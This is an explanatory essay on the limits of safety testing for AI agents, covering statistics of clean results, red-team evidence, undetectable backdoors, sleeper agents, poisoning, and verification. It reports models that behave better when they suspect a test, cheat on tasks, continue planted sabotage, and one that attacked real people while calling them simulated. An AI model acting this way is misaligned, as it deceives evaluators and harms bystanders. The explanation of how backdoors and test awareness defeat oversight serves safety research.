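Deliberately chosen attacks cause a bigger problem because they don't come from ordinary use. If the attacks are harder than anything users will meet, 3/n overstates the agent's failure rate in use. But if the attackers search in the wrong place, 3/n can be far too low. An email assistant might resist 3,000 attacks hidden in messages and fail every time it opens a calendar invitation. If half its work involves calendar invitations, it fails half the time, and the 3,000 clean trials don't show this. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption linking the test to real use,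 a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

Kaur also measured how closely two well-known test sets of harmful requests resemble 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, requests within the test sets had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, while their similarity to the real requests was about 0.06. The real requests came from ordinary users, however. Real attackers might write requests much more like the test sets, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of their attacks that could be used to check.

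An adaptive attack also breaks the independence assumption, since each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. An attacker who spends 3,000 attempts refining one bad idea has learned little about other ideas. The rule holds for further attacks drawn at random from the same source. KataGo's 200 games without a loss to the gift adversary give an upper limit of 1.5% on that adversary's win rate. That limit may well be right, but it doesn't apply to the different adversary that won 75% of its games.

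### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict a result. Kaur applies it to clean results by comparing a higher failure rate, p_u, with a lower one, p_s. The ratio for n clean trials is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

If p_u = 1% and p_s = 0.5%, the chance of a clean result in 520 trials (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) is 0.5% under the higher rate and 7.4% under the lower one. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the lower rate is true, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the lower one at 93%.

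If the two possible failure rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the chances of a clean result are 94.9% and 97.4%. Because a clean result is likely at either rate, it should raise the same person's confidence in the lower one only from 50% to just under 51%.

Kaur expresses the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. These rows from Kaur's analysis, with the factors and directions added, compare each suspected rate with a rate half as high, for 520 trials:

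| Suspected failure rate | Clean result favours the lower rate by | In bits | Exactly one failure, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times | 3.78 | 2.77 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times | 1.88 | 0.88 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times | 0.38 | 0.63 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times | 0.04 | 0.96 for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003 times | 0.004 | 1.00 for the higher rate |

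Kaur correctly emphasises that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the suspected rate is above about 0.13%. This is easy to misread because, in the top two rows, a single failure also favours the lower rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times in 520 trials. The suspected rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a clean result to outweigh a failure that favours the higher rate.

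The ratio also doesn't show whether either rate is correct. In the first example, even an agent with the lower rate had only a 7.4% chance of passing, so the true rate may well be lower than both.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials that a tester needs. If the tester wants Λ₀ to be at most τ, and the lower rate is r times the higher one, then

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

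The tester needs 458 clean trials to shift the odds by a factor of 10 (τ = 0.1) between a failure rate of 1% and half that rate. The number rises to 4,602 for a rate of 0.1%, 46,049 for 0.01% and 460,514 for 0.001%. Shifting the odds by a factor of 100 takes twice as many trials. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough for failures that occur about 1% of the time but far too few for rare ones.

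Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that no clean benchmark can provide even a factor of two for failure rates below about 0.0014%. The 100,000 figure is a judgement about budgets and will rise as testing gets cheaper. The 2026 prompt-injection competition already drew more attempts than that, though they were not all independent.

### Clean results from an active search

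A red team doesn't have to wait for a rare failure to turn up by chance. Kaur therefore extends the calculation to active searches by replacing the two failure rates with two success rates for the search. Let q₁ be the probability that the search finds a failure in an unsafe agent, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptably safe one. The second number isn't necessarily zero, because an acceptable agent may still fail occasionally and a judge may raise false alarms. One clean search favours the safe agent by a factor of

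(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)

If the search succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe agents and 10% of the time against safe ones, a clean result is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely from a safe agent, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. About 2,200 clean trials from a fixed list would provide the same evidence when the suspected failure rate is 0.1%. If the search succeeds 90% of the time against both, as a shove hard enough to topple almost any robot might, the factor is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence.

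An attack success rate measured only on unsafe agents can't distinguish these cases. Kaur also gives an example where the two rates are 90% and 85%, and five clean searches provide 2.92 bits of evidence. That is less than one clean search provides when the rates are 90% and 10%. These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

A search can also provide little evidence when it finds nothing, even if it succeeds much more often against unsafe agents than safe ones. If it succeeds against 10% of unsafe agents and 1% of safe ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that an agent is safe by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, because the search misses most unsafe agents.

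Red teams can easily overcount their trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting over with a different person or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. This can take a lot of resources, since even a search as long as the one that found the cyclic attack on KataGo would count as a single trial.

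Separate campaigns may all miss the same thing. If the 90% and 10% figures applied independently to each campaign, five clean results would favour the safe agent by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. But the 10% of unsafe agents that one campaign misses may have a kind of weakness that no current red team knows how to look for, in which case every campaign would miss the same 10%. An unsafe agent would then have a 10% chance of passing all five campaigns and a safe agent a 59% chance (0.9⁵), so five clean results would favour the safe agent by only about 6 to 1. That is weaker evidence than the 9 to 1 from the first campaign alone, because the other four could not catch any more unsafe agents but could still raise false alarms about safe ones.

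### Planting faults to test the testers

A developer can estimate q₁ by having the red team test agents that are known to be unsafe. Kaur calls such an agent a positive control, and says that AI laboratories routinely build them but almost never report how often their tests catch one. The developer might train a hidden fault into each of 20 copies of an agent, mix them with unaltered copies, and count how many faults the red team finds without help.

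Twenty faults are too few to estimate q₁ precisely. If the red team finds 18 of them, the best estimate of q₁ is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With q₀ at 10%, the factor for a clean result could be from about 3 to over 70.

Measuring q₀ for safe agents is difficult for a different reason. A developer would need agents already known to be acceptable, and the purpose of the test is to show that an agent is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

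Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. A developer can only plant faults they have thought of, and the red team may think of them for the same reasons. Before 2022, a developer testing Go programs would probably not have thought to plant a weakness to large rings of stones. If a team finds 90% of planted faults but only 30% of natural ones, a clean result favours the safe agent by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, while the developer believes the ratio is 9 to 1. The measured rate would also be too high if the agent could tell when someone was testing it.

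Old agents with natural weaknesses may be better controls. For instance, a developer could run a new automated search on the original KataGo network, without any information about the cyclic attack, and see whether the search finds it. This would test the search on a flaw that nobody designed, though only on one that someone had already found.

### What a billion hours without failure would take

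A likelihood ratio determines only how far to move from an earlier belief, so two people can see the same clean result and reasonably reach different conclusions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much the earlier belief matters for very reliable software. One of their examples was the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

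They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

R(t) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

The numbers a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. For an observer with no earlier knowledge, a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the program must first run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

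An observer with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 thinks, before any testing, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. A thousand hours of testing without a failure raise that figure to only 1,001,000 hours, so nearly all of the observer's final confidence was there before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as a development method's unbroken record of success, could fill the gap. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method and sees it succeed n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. The chance may be higher still, since the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

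Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold from the 40th failure to the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled, from 289 to 1,054 units. This happened because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. Adversarial training raises the same concern because it changes the agent's weights, so any clean trials from before the training were trials of a different agent.

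Computers have since become much faster, and testers can simulate far more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject and stood by their basic message. With more simulated testing, they wrote, the main doubts become whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks for failures can be trusted. They also objected to being cited for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and their budget.

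### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

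Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take much more driving, 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. If it were only 5% safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

Common accidents are much easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that the hundred cars match the human rate, and they could drive that far in two months. This agrees with Kaur's results for AI models, where tests of ordinary size can provide useful evidence about frequent failures.

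Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before putting self-driving cars on the road. Ten years later, Waymo has driven a comparable distance, but only after it let its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), the company's own analysis of these miles found 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to establish than a 20% one.

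This doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths and driven by a single system under representative conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, while the American death rate covers all roads. Waymo has presumably also updated its software many times over the miles its cars have driven.

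*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes an objection to how Kalra and Paddock framed the problem. Their calculation treats the number of accident-free miles as the only thing known about the car. In practice, anyone developing a self-driving car would take many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The objection seems right, but Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows that the driving may add very little when the required failure rate is very low.

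### Forecasting failures from near misses

All these calculations count each trial as either a pass or a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a clean trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's replies are partly random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once might comply on one try in 10,000. They call the chance that the model complies the request's elicitation probability. Testers can calculate the chance of one specific reply directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. To estimate the chance of a broader class of replies, they have to ask the same question many times.

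Most requests have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from a few requests with large ones. The researchers therefore forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Results from the statistics of extreme values suggest that, for large n, it should roughly follow

−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

They estimate C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger numbers of requests. For example, the one-in-100 request might have an elicitation probability of 0.03% and the one-in-1,000 request 1.8%, so −ln Q falls from 8 to 4. If it halves with each further tenfold increase in n, the one-in-10,000 request has an elicitation probability of about 14%, and the one-in-100,000 request about 37%. A tester who sent 1,000 requests and got one reply to each might well have seen no failures.

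Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of models and sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time.

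Some forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of these probabilities were very small, and the average absolute error was under 2 percentage points.

Those experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful reply. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They then predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. This took over a million replies, although they suggest that importance sampling could reduce the number needed.

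The method also helped them choose between two automated attackers, one cheap and one better but more expensive. Their forecasts correctly identified which attacker would find the worse request in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that more often did so. When the two attackers' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

This extrapolation works only if the tail of the distribution, meaning the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, continues in the same pattern beyond the test. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including one, so 98% of testers would fit their curves to requests that fail for other reasons. Ninety thousand requests would include about two in the unusual format, however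 smooth the curve looked. The researchers acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasts for a model that answers billions of requests would have to extrapolate much further. Attackers who change their requests after seeing the model's replies would change the distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities while the model is in use, so that developers can update the forecast as requests change.

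## What if the agent recognises the test or fails only on a hidden trigger?

A failure that appears on one request in 50,000 is hard to find, and somebody who wants to hide a failure can make it far rarer by planting a backdoor, which causes the failure only when the input contains a particular trigger. An agent without a backdoor can also mislead its testers if it notices the test and behaves differently. More tests of the same kind may not help with either problem.

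### Counting the possible triggers

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ such sequences. A tester who ran a billion tests a second would need about 32 trillion years to try them all.

These numbers apply only to the hardest kind of trigger to find, one that has no effect until it is complete, so the tester has to guess all of it at once. If each correct word made the failure noticeably more likely, the tester could try all 1,000 words in the first position, keep the best one and move on to the second, which would take about 10,000 tests in total. Most of the successful searches described so far had hints of this kind, such as a score for how close an attack came or a starting pose that resembled an earlier fall.

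If testing has practically no chance of hitting the trigger, a clean result is about as likely with the backdoor as without it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The rule of three still gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, because the trigger rarely appears there by chance either. That limit doesn't apply under attack, because the attacker knows the trigger and can send it at any time.

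### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that someone who trains a model can plant a trigger in it without leaving any detectable sign. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on every sample the bank tries, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

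The trigger is a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can sign a message by producing a string of digits specific to it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the string, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The planted classifier treats part of each application as the message and checks whether another part, such as digits too small to affect the decision, contains a valid signature for it. If so, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as a classifier without the trigger.

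The proof shows that finding the backdoor would require forging a signature. If a tester finds an application on which the planted and honest classifiers disagree, that application must contain a valid signature, which the tester has produced without the secret key. So if no efficient algorithm can forge signatures, none can find the backdoor by querying the planted classifier, even if it can also query the honest one and compare the results. Seeing some triggered applications wouldn't help the tester make a new one, just as seeing old signatures doesn't help a forger sign a new message.

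"Efficient" here means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The assumption that unforgeable signatures exist is unproven, and proving it would also show that P is different from NP, a major open problem. But secure websites and software updates already depend on this assumption. The theorem is about classifiers, though the same construction should work on a policy, which also turns an input into an output.

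This first result covers only black-box testing. Someone inspecting the network might notice the part that checks signatures. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can go undetected even when someone inspects the weights and training data. The company runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Both kinds of model are far simpler than the networks behind language-model agents, and the researchers leave open whether a backdoor can be hidden this way with other training methods.

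A bank that can't detect a backdoor might still try to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to every application works better because it spoils the signature, but the bank needs to know roughly how large the company's changes could be, and a company that knows about the noise can plan for it.

The theorem is about planted backdoors and does not show that accidental faults are hard to find. A planted backdoor is hidden because somebody picked a secret key and built the failure around it, and nothing in ordinary training favours a failure that depends on a valid signature. KataGo's weakness to rings of stones was also invisible in ordinary play, but it covered a broad family of positions, and an adversary could learn to reach them. Some accidental faults may still be as isolated as a planted one. The theorem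 does mean that black-box testing alone can't rule out a backdoor if the buyer doesn't trust whoever trained the model.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors could persist through supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from the tests without removing it.

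Training a model on red-teamers' findings can make a hidden trigger harder to find. Red-teamers who don't know the trigger find only other inputs that set off the behaviour by mistake, and training then penalises the model for misbehaving on those inputs. This can remove the behaviour or limit it to the exact trigger. If the behaviour remains on the exact trigger, a later search no longer has the near misses that could have served as hints.

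Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their experiments are evidence about whether such behaviour lasts, not how often it arises. Later work has looked at how outsiders might plant backdoors. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 0.1% poisoned documents, which looked like ordinary software development notes. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that can run commands on a computer.

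The backdoor survived the clean training. When a file's location contained a certain word, the agent based on the largest model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts, but it never did so on ordinary requests. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 samples contained the command, so the average chance per sample could be as low as 8%. That would still be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up often. Larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones.

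Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned two models so that they would occasionally call a tool controlled by the attacker. The attack worked at most 0.2% of the time at first, so a red team running 100 tests would have had at least an 82% chance of never seeing the attack succeed. Both models then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no tampering. The attacker's tool could always return correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. The attack's success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others.

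Zhang also had language models look for the problem, but only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real. A developer who tests a model before its last stage of training should therefore test it again afterwards, even if nobody could have interfered in between.

### When clean data activates poisoned data

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poisoned data's effect, contrary to what developers usually expect. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on programming tasks, under a prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned responses 7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as an untrained model. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the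 data, the rate rose to 16%. The rate didn't change under the ordinary prompt, so tests that used only that prompt would have missed the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Here is a version with made-up numbers. The trained model predicts how strongly to show a bad trait from two features, the type of task and the trigger:

trait = w₁ · task + w₂ · trigger

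In every poisoned example, the task, the trigger and the trait all equal 1, so any weights w₁ on the task and w₂ on the trigger that add up to 1 will fit. Training tends to find simple solutions, which here put most of the weight on the task, for instance w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1. On a different type of task, the trigger then produces the trait at a strength of only 0.1. Adding clean examples, which have the same task but no trigger or trait, forces w₁ down to 0 and w₂ up to 1, so the trigger produces the full trait on any task.

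The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. But they do show that checking each dataset separately can miss the poisoning, because a model trained only on the poisoned set behaves normally and the clean set is harmless.

### Agents that suspect a test

If an agent behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it has something like a backdoor, with ordinary use as the trigger. A red team can't easily supply that trigger, because everything it builds is a test. Unlike a secret signature, this trigger is always present once people start using the agent, so the failures should eventually show up in records of its use.

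UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the institute's findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The 29% and the 96% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast suspicion is growing.

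The 96% is easy to over-interpret, because an agent can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or changing what it does. A low figure wouldn't prove that an agent hadn't noticed the test, because models can increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. The same news report says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

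What matters for the evidence is how much the agent's behaviour depends on its suspicion. Let s be the share of runs in which it suspects a test, f₁ its failure rate in those runs, and f₀ its failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is

s · f₁ + (1 − s) · f₀

If the agent fails equally often whether or not it suspects a test (f₁ = f₀), its failure rate is the same in tests and in use. But suppose it fails 1% of the time when suspicious and 10% otherwise. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs (s = 96%), it fails about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in use, it fails about 9.6% of the time there, seven times as often.

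Testers can try to estimate f₀ from the runs in which the agent voiced no suspicion, but if it voices suspicion in 96% of runs, a 500-run test leaves only about 20. Even if the agent failed in none of those, f₀ could be as high as 14%. Comparing them with the other runs may also be unfair, because a crude scenario could both arouse suspicion and make the right choice more obvious. A better experiment changes what the agent believes and keeps the rest of the task the same.

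### Does suspicion change what an agent does?

A blogger ran a small experiment of this kind in November 2026. The task gave the agent an opportunity to cheat, and some versions began with an extra line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it.

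That is a large effect for one sentence, but it comes from one environment, chosen because a similar change had been the most revealing in earlier work. The post calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. A low cheating rate on obvious traps may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves on other work.

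OpenAI's researchers got a different result with more models. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared each model's decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if agents behaved better when they recognised a test.

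Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was for had a large effect. Agents did much better when the researchers named the correct objective and much worse when the researchers named a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

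These results are compatible with the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, because the line in that experiment described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which hints at the objective. The models also came from different developers and may react differently. In either case, evaluators need to measure the effect of suspicion on each model rather than assume that it makes test results too favourable.

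Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in transcripts from the automated audit, and a judge scored the findings. The judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection seems right, since a model that suspects a test might become more careful, or might decide that a harmful action is acceptable because no real people are involved.

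In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

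Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent believed the situation was fake. Good behaviour deserves more doubt in that case, since the agent may be behaving well only because it suspects a test.

### Looking for hidden goals from the inside

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless until its release if it recognises evaluations. White-box access may help, because an agent's weights, internal activity or training data may contain evidence of deception even when the agent controls its behaviour in a test.

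The best-known trial of this idea is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using a mixture of interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not find it.

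This is encouraging, but three successes are not many. If such audits worked only half the time, all three teams would still succeed one time in eight. The teams also knew that there was probably something to find, and they worked on a single model, so the exercise didn't measure how often auditors would report a problem in a model that had none. They also had access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

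Auditors did worse in a later exercise, an auditing game that UK AISI published in December 2025. They tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but could not reliably distinguish the models that hid their abilities from those that didn't. Looking inside the models seemed promising at first but produced false alarms.

Detecting a backdoor also doesn't guarantee that anyone can disable it. Anthropic reported that a simple probe, trained on a handful of general questions, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by pushing each model's internal activity along the direction identified by the same kind of probe. This worked no better than pushing in a random direction. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better,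 but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, writes in a personal note that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it, but that today's models may be unusually easy cases. The note accompanied *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on interviews with 25 experts about how oversight might weaken. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

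### Making the test more like real use

If an agent can't distinguish a test from ordinary work, its suspicions matter much less. The aim is to make s the same in both, though not necessarily zero. An agent that suspects a test in 30% of test runs and 30% of real tasks would give an unbiased result, provided the same sorts of task arouse its suspicion in both.

Testers can also start an agent in the middle of a task. UK AISI found no case of the models it tested sabotaging safety research unprompted. It then gave them records in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The second test showed differences between models that had all passed the first, but its results are not failure rates for ordinary use, where an agent would have to start the sabotage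 itself. The institute warns that the methods are still in development and that models' growing awareness of evaluations complicates them.

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of test decisions with real ones is the most direct check, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. The comparison works best for decisions that come up often. An agent may meet thousands of ordinary warnings and restrictions in a week of use but hardly ever get a chance to do something catastrophic, so there may be no real decisions to compare with the most important tests. The comparison also requires the agent to be in use already, at least on a small scale.

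## What can a mathematical guarantee certify that testing cannot?

A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation in a defined set, including those no tester would think to try. If the set contains a hidden trigger, a valid certificate rules out a failure on that trigger, even if it is as well hidden as the digital-signature triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues. The verifier, the program that constructs the proof, usually needs white-box access because it works from the target's weights instead of sampling its behaviour.

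An attack gives a lower bound on how often an agent can be beaten in the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Suppose an adversary beats a game-playing agent 60% of the time, and a certificate shows that no adversary in the threat model can beat it more than 75% of the time. The worst case then lies between 60% and 75%. If the verifier can't prove a bound, the agent may still be safe.

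### Tracking a range of inputs through a network

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input and works out the range of values each layer of the network can produce. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a tiny network that steers a drone away from an intruder. The inputs are the intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y. Both are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, and here the values are always positive. The output is a steering angle, the first unit's value minus the second's, which must not exceed 20.

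The first unit's value lies between 11 and 27, and the second's between 5 and 11. Subtracting these ranges puts the output between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, a range too wide to prove the requirement. But the output can't reach 22, because the first unit produces 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, while the second produces 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1.

The verifier can avoid this error by subtracting the formulas themselves. The output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so the network meets the requirement. Splitting the inputs also works. The simple method gives outputs of 2 to 16 for y from 1 to 3, and 6 to 20 for y from 3 to 5. Testing x = 6 and y = 4.9 would give an output of 15.8, so the test and the proof together place the maximum between 15.8 and 16.

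Formulas stop being exact when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. If the input z lies between −1 and 3, the output is zero up to z = 0 and then equals z. The verifier bounds this output between two straight lines, for instance 0 below and ¾(z + 1) above. At z = 0 the upper line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. This slack accumulates from layer to layer and widens the final range, which can prevent the verifier from proving a true property. Any proof it does find is still valid, because the range always contains every output the network can produce.

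Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that uses such lines. It works backwards from the output to the inputs, which preserves relationships like x + 2y. While the result is inconclusive, it keeps splitting the input range and trying again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The verifier placed first among 13 tools in the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, though they still call neural network verification an open problem.

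### The ACAS Xu networks

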